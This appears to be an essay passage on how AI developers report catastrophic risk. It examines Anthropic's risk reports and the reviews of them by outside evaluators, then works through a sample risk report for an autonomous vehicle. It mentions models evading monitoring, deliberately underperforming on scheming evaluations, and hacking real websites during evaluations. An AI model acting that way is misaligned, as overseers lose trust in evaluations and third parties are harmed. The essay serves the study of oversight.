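Anthropic, which publishes the most detailed risk reports of any AI company, uses words. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk that its models' misaligned actions would contribute to a later catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". The first full edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February, rated four kinds of catastrophic risk:

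| Risk | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| New types of chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

It also distinguishes between the risk that Anthropic's models add to what other developers already impose and the risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. This is good practice because a company can truthfully report a tiny added risk even when the industry as a whole is dangerous.

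The August edition, also called *Risk Report* (2026), sets out a more formal argument about misalignment, meaning behaviour by a model that its developers would consider clearly wrong. It divides the risk into several kinds and treats each as the product of the probability that the misalignment exists, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. It gives these factors in words rather than numbers. For example, it rates severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed as "very unlikely", and safeguards as "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from it.

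Verbal probabilities are difficult to multiply. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very unlikely" as anything up to 10%. If a reader takes a "very unlikely" misalignment to have a 1% to 10% chance of existing, and a "somewhat likely" mitigation to have a 50% to 70% chance of working, the chance that the misalignment exists and escapes mitigation is between 0.3% and 5%. A regulator could not tell from that range whether the risk was below a limit of 1%, and the whole range is far too high to show that the risk meets a limit of one in ten million.

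Much of the argument also depends on the first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to evade Anthropic's checks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic itself acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Multiplying the claims' probabilities as if they were independent would then be the same mistake as squaring the failure rate of two identical detectors.

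Anthropic reasoned that the risk from misalignment was "very low" but reported it as "low" because its uncertainty had increased. Mowshowitz agrees with the more cautious rating. However, the rating combines the estimated risk with a margin for error, and a regulator needs to see the two separately.

#### The outside reviews

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed parts of both editions, and each time it accepted the rating but criticised the case for it. In its review of the February section on automated research, METR (2026) concluded that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating based only on the evidence in the report. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey, and its summary had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR agreed with the rating because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

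Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) followed the same pattern in their October review of the August section on misalignment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They also thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If low risk depends on limited capabilities, each more capable model weakens the case for keeping the rating, even if the safeguards don't change.

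Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither. The next review, in November, was based on greater access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. For a regulator who works with thresholds, the disagreement about the threshold matters more than the agreement that risk was low.

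The accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on a lot of non-public data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR about what the missing evidence shows.

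Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims. AI companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. This seems true of the ratings above, but part of the problem is easier to fix than the science, because a company could state in advance what evidence would change its rating.

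Google DeepMind's work on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, comes closer to such a claim. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong and colleagues describe 16 tests of whether a model can evade oversight and reason about its own situation, and argue that a model that does not pass them is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming. "Almost certainly" is as vague as "very low", and the argument fails if a model can deliberately underperform. But the claim does specify when it stops applying, which is once a model passes the tests.

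### A sample report for the vehicle

The operator of the vehicle has counts, so its report can include numbers as well as conditions.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | The vehicle with the controller software that the operator tested on the track |
| Claim | With at least 95% confidence, the vehicle has a collision on fewer than 1 trip in 2,800, if the assumptions below hold |
| Result against the limit | The operator has not shown that the vehicle meets the limit of 1 in 5,000 |
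| Best estimate and range | 1 in 10,000, with a range of 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 2,800 at 90% joint confidence |
| Data | 20 hazards in 20,000 recorded steps; 5 failures in 5,000 staged hazards; one test campaign, whose size the operator fixed in advance |
| Most influential parameter | The controller's failure probability, q. Learning that q is exactly 0.001 would lower the upper bound to about 1 in 6,700. Learning the same about the hazard rate, p, would lower it only to about 1 in 4,300 |
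| Environment covered | The suburban route where the operator recorded the hazards, in the same season and weather, with trips that average 100 steps. The city centre is excluded |
| Structural doubts | If hazards come in clusters, the best estimate could rise to 1 in 1,800. If other drivers run into the vehicle from behind, it could rise to 1 in 1,700. If both happen, it could rise to about 1 in 950. Real hazards may also be harder than staged ones, by an unknown amount |
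| The claim is void if | The vehicle meets seven or more hazards in any block of 2,000 steps; a collision occurs in a way that the model does not include; hazards follow one another more closely than chance would explain; or anyone changes the controller software |
| Expiry | After 1,000 trips, or sooner if the claim becomes void |

The row on structural doubts is the most troubling because all three calculated alternatives are worse than the upper bound in the claim. The 95% confidence therefore has little value to a reader who thinks clusters or rear collisions are likely. The operator has no data from which to calculate an overall probability that the model is right, so the report gives the effect of each doubt instead, as the nuclear guidance recommends. The regulator can then see which doubts to investigate.

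The conditions for voiding the claim will sometimes raise a false alarm. If p is still 0.001, seven or more hazards are unlikely in any one block of 2,000 steps, but a thousand trips contain about 50 such blocks, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 20%. An alarm should therefore lead to a pause and a new count of hazards, not a permanent ban. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but changes in the road would take longer to detect.

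An AI developer without a defensible probability estimate could still complete much of this table. It could name the model version, the uses covered, the assumption the argument most depends on and the observations that would void the argument. Anthropic's first claim, for example, would be void if a model had evaded monitoring undetected for a long time. Mowshowitz considers past failures relevant here. He says that Anthropic gave models unintended internet access 141,006 times during evaluations, and learned only from a later review that the models had hacked real websites in three incidents. Listing such observations in advance avoids later arguments about whether they count.

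### Are ranges too wide to act on?

The vehicle's upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 18, and the limit lies between them, so the report can't establish whether the vehicle meets the limit. But the range and the most influential parameter help the regulator identify options other than approval and rejection. The regulator could allow 1,000 trips, during which the expected number of collisions is 0.1 at the best estimate and 0.36 at the upper bound. It could also restrict the vehicle to roads with fewer hazards, or require more hazard tests first.

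Sometimes a range is too wide to support any decision, as when an upper bound on a probability is 1. Only new evidence or a guess could then narrow it. Replacing the range with a single guessed probability makes the guess look like evidence, and it moves the decision from the regulator to whoever chose the number.

A better objection is that upper bounds penalise new systems. Suppose human drivers have a collision on 1 trip in 2,500 on the same route. The vehicle's upper bound is 1 in 2,800, so the evidence already favours it, even though it has not met the limit of 1 in 5,000. Keeping the vehicle off the road until it has more data would probably cause more collisions than it prevented. The problem is the fixed limit, since comparing the same upper bound with the human rate gives a clear answer. Many AI systems have no such comparison, either because nothing else does the same job or because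 the feared harm has never happened.

Decision-makers often need one number, if only because a licence is either granted or refused. Nuclear regulators have worked that way for decades. The right number depends on the decision. An insurer setting a premium for many unrelated trips can use the mean of 1 in 7,900, while a regulator who wants strong evidence that the limit is met needs the upper bound of 1 in 2,800. The regulator should choose which number applies before the operator calculates either, or the operator will be tempted to choose the one that meets the limit.

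The number also needs to stay with its conditions when people repeat it. The Reactor Safety Study contained a long discussion of uncertainty, but its comparison with meteorites was much easier to repeat. Barrett and colleagues recommend that analysts use pictures where possible to show executives how confident they are in an estimate, since the people who approve a deployment may have little technical background. For the vehicle, a single line would be enough, with the range drawn from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 2,800, a dot at 1 in 10,000, and a mark at 1 in 5,000 for the limit.
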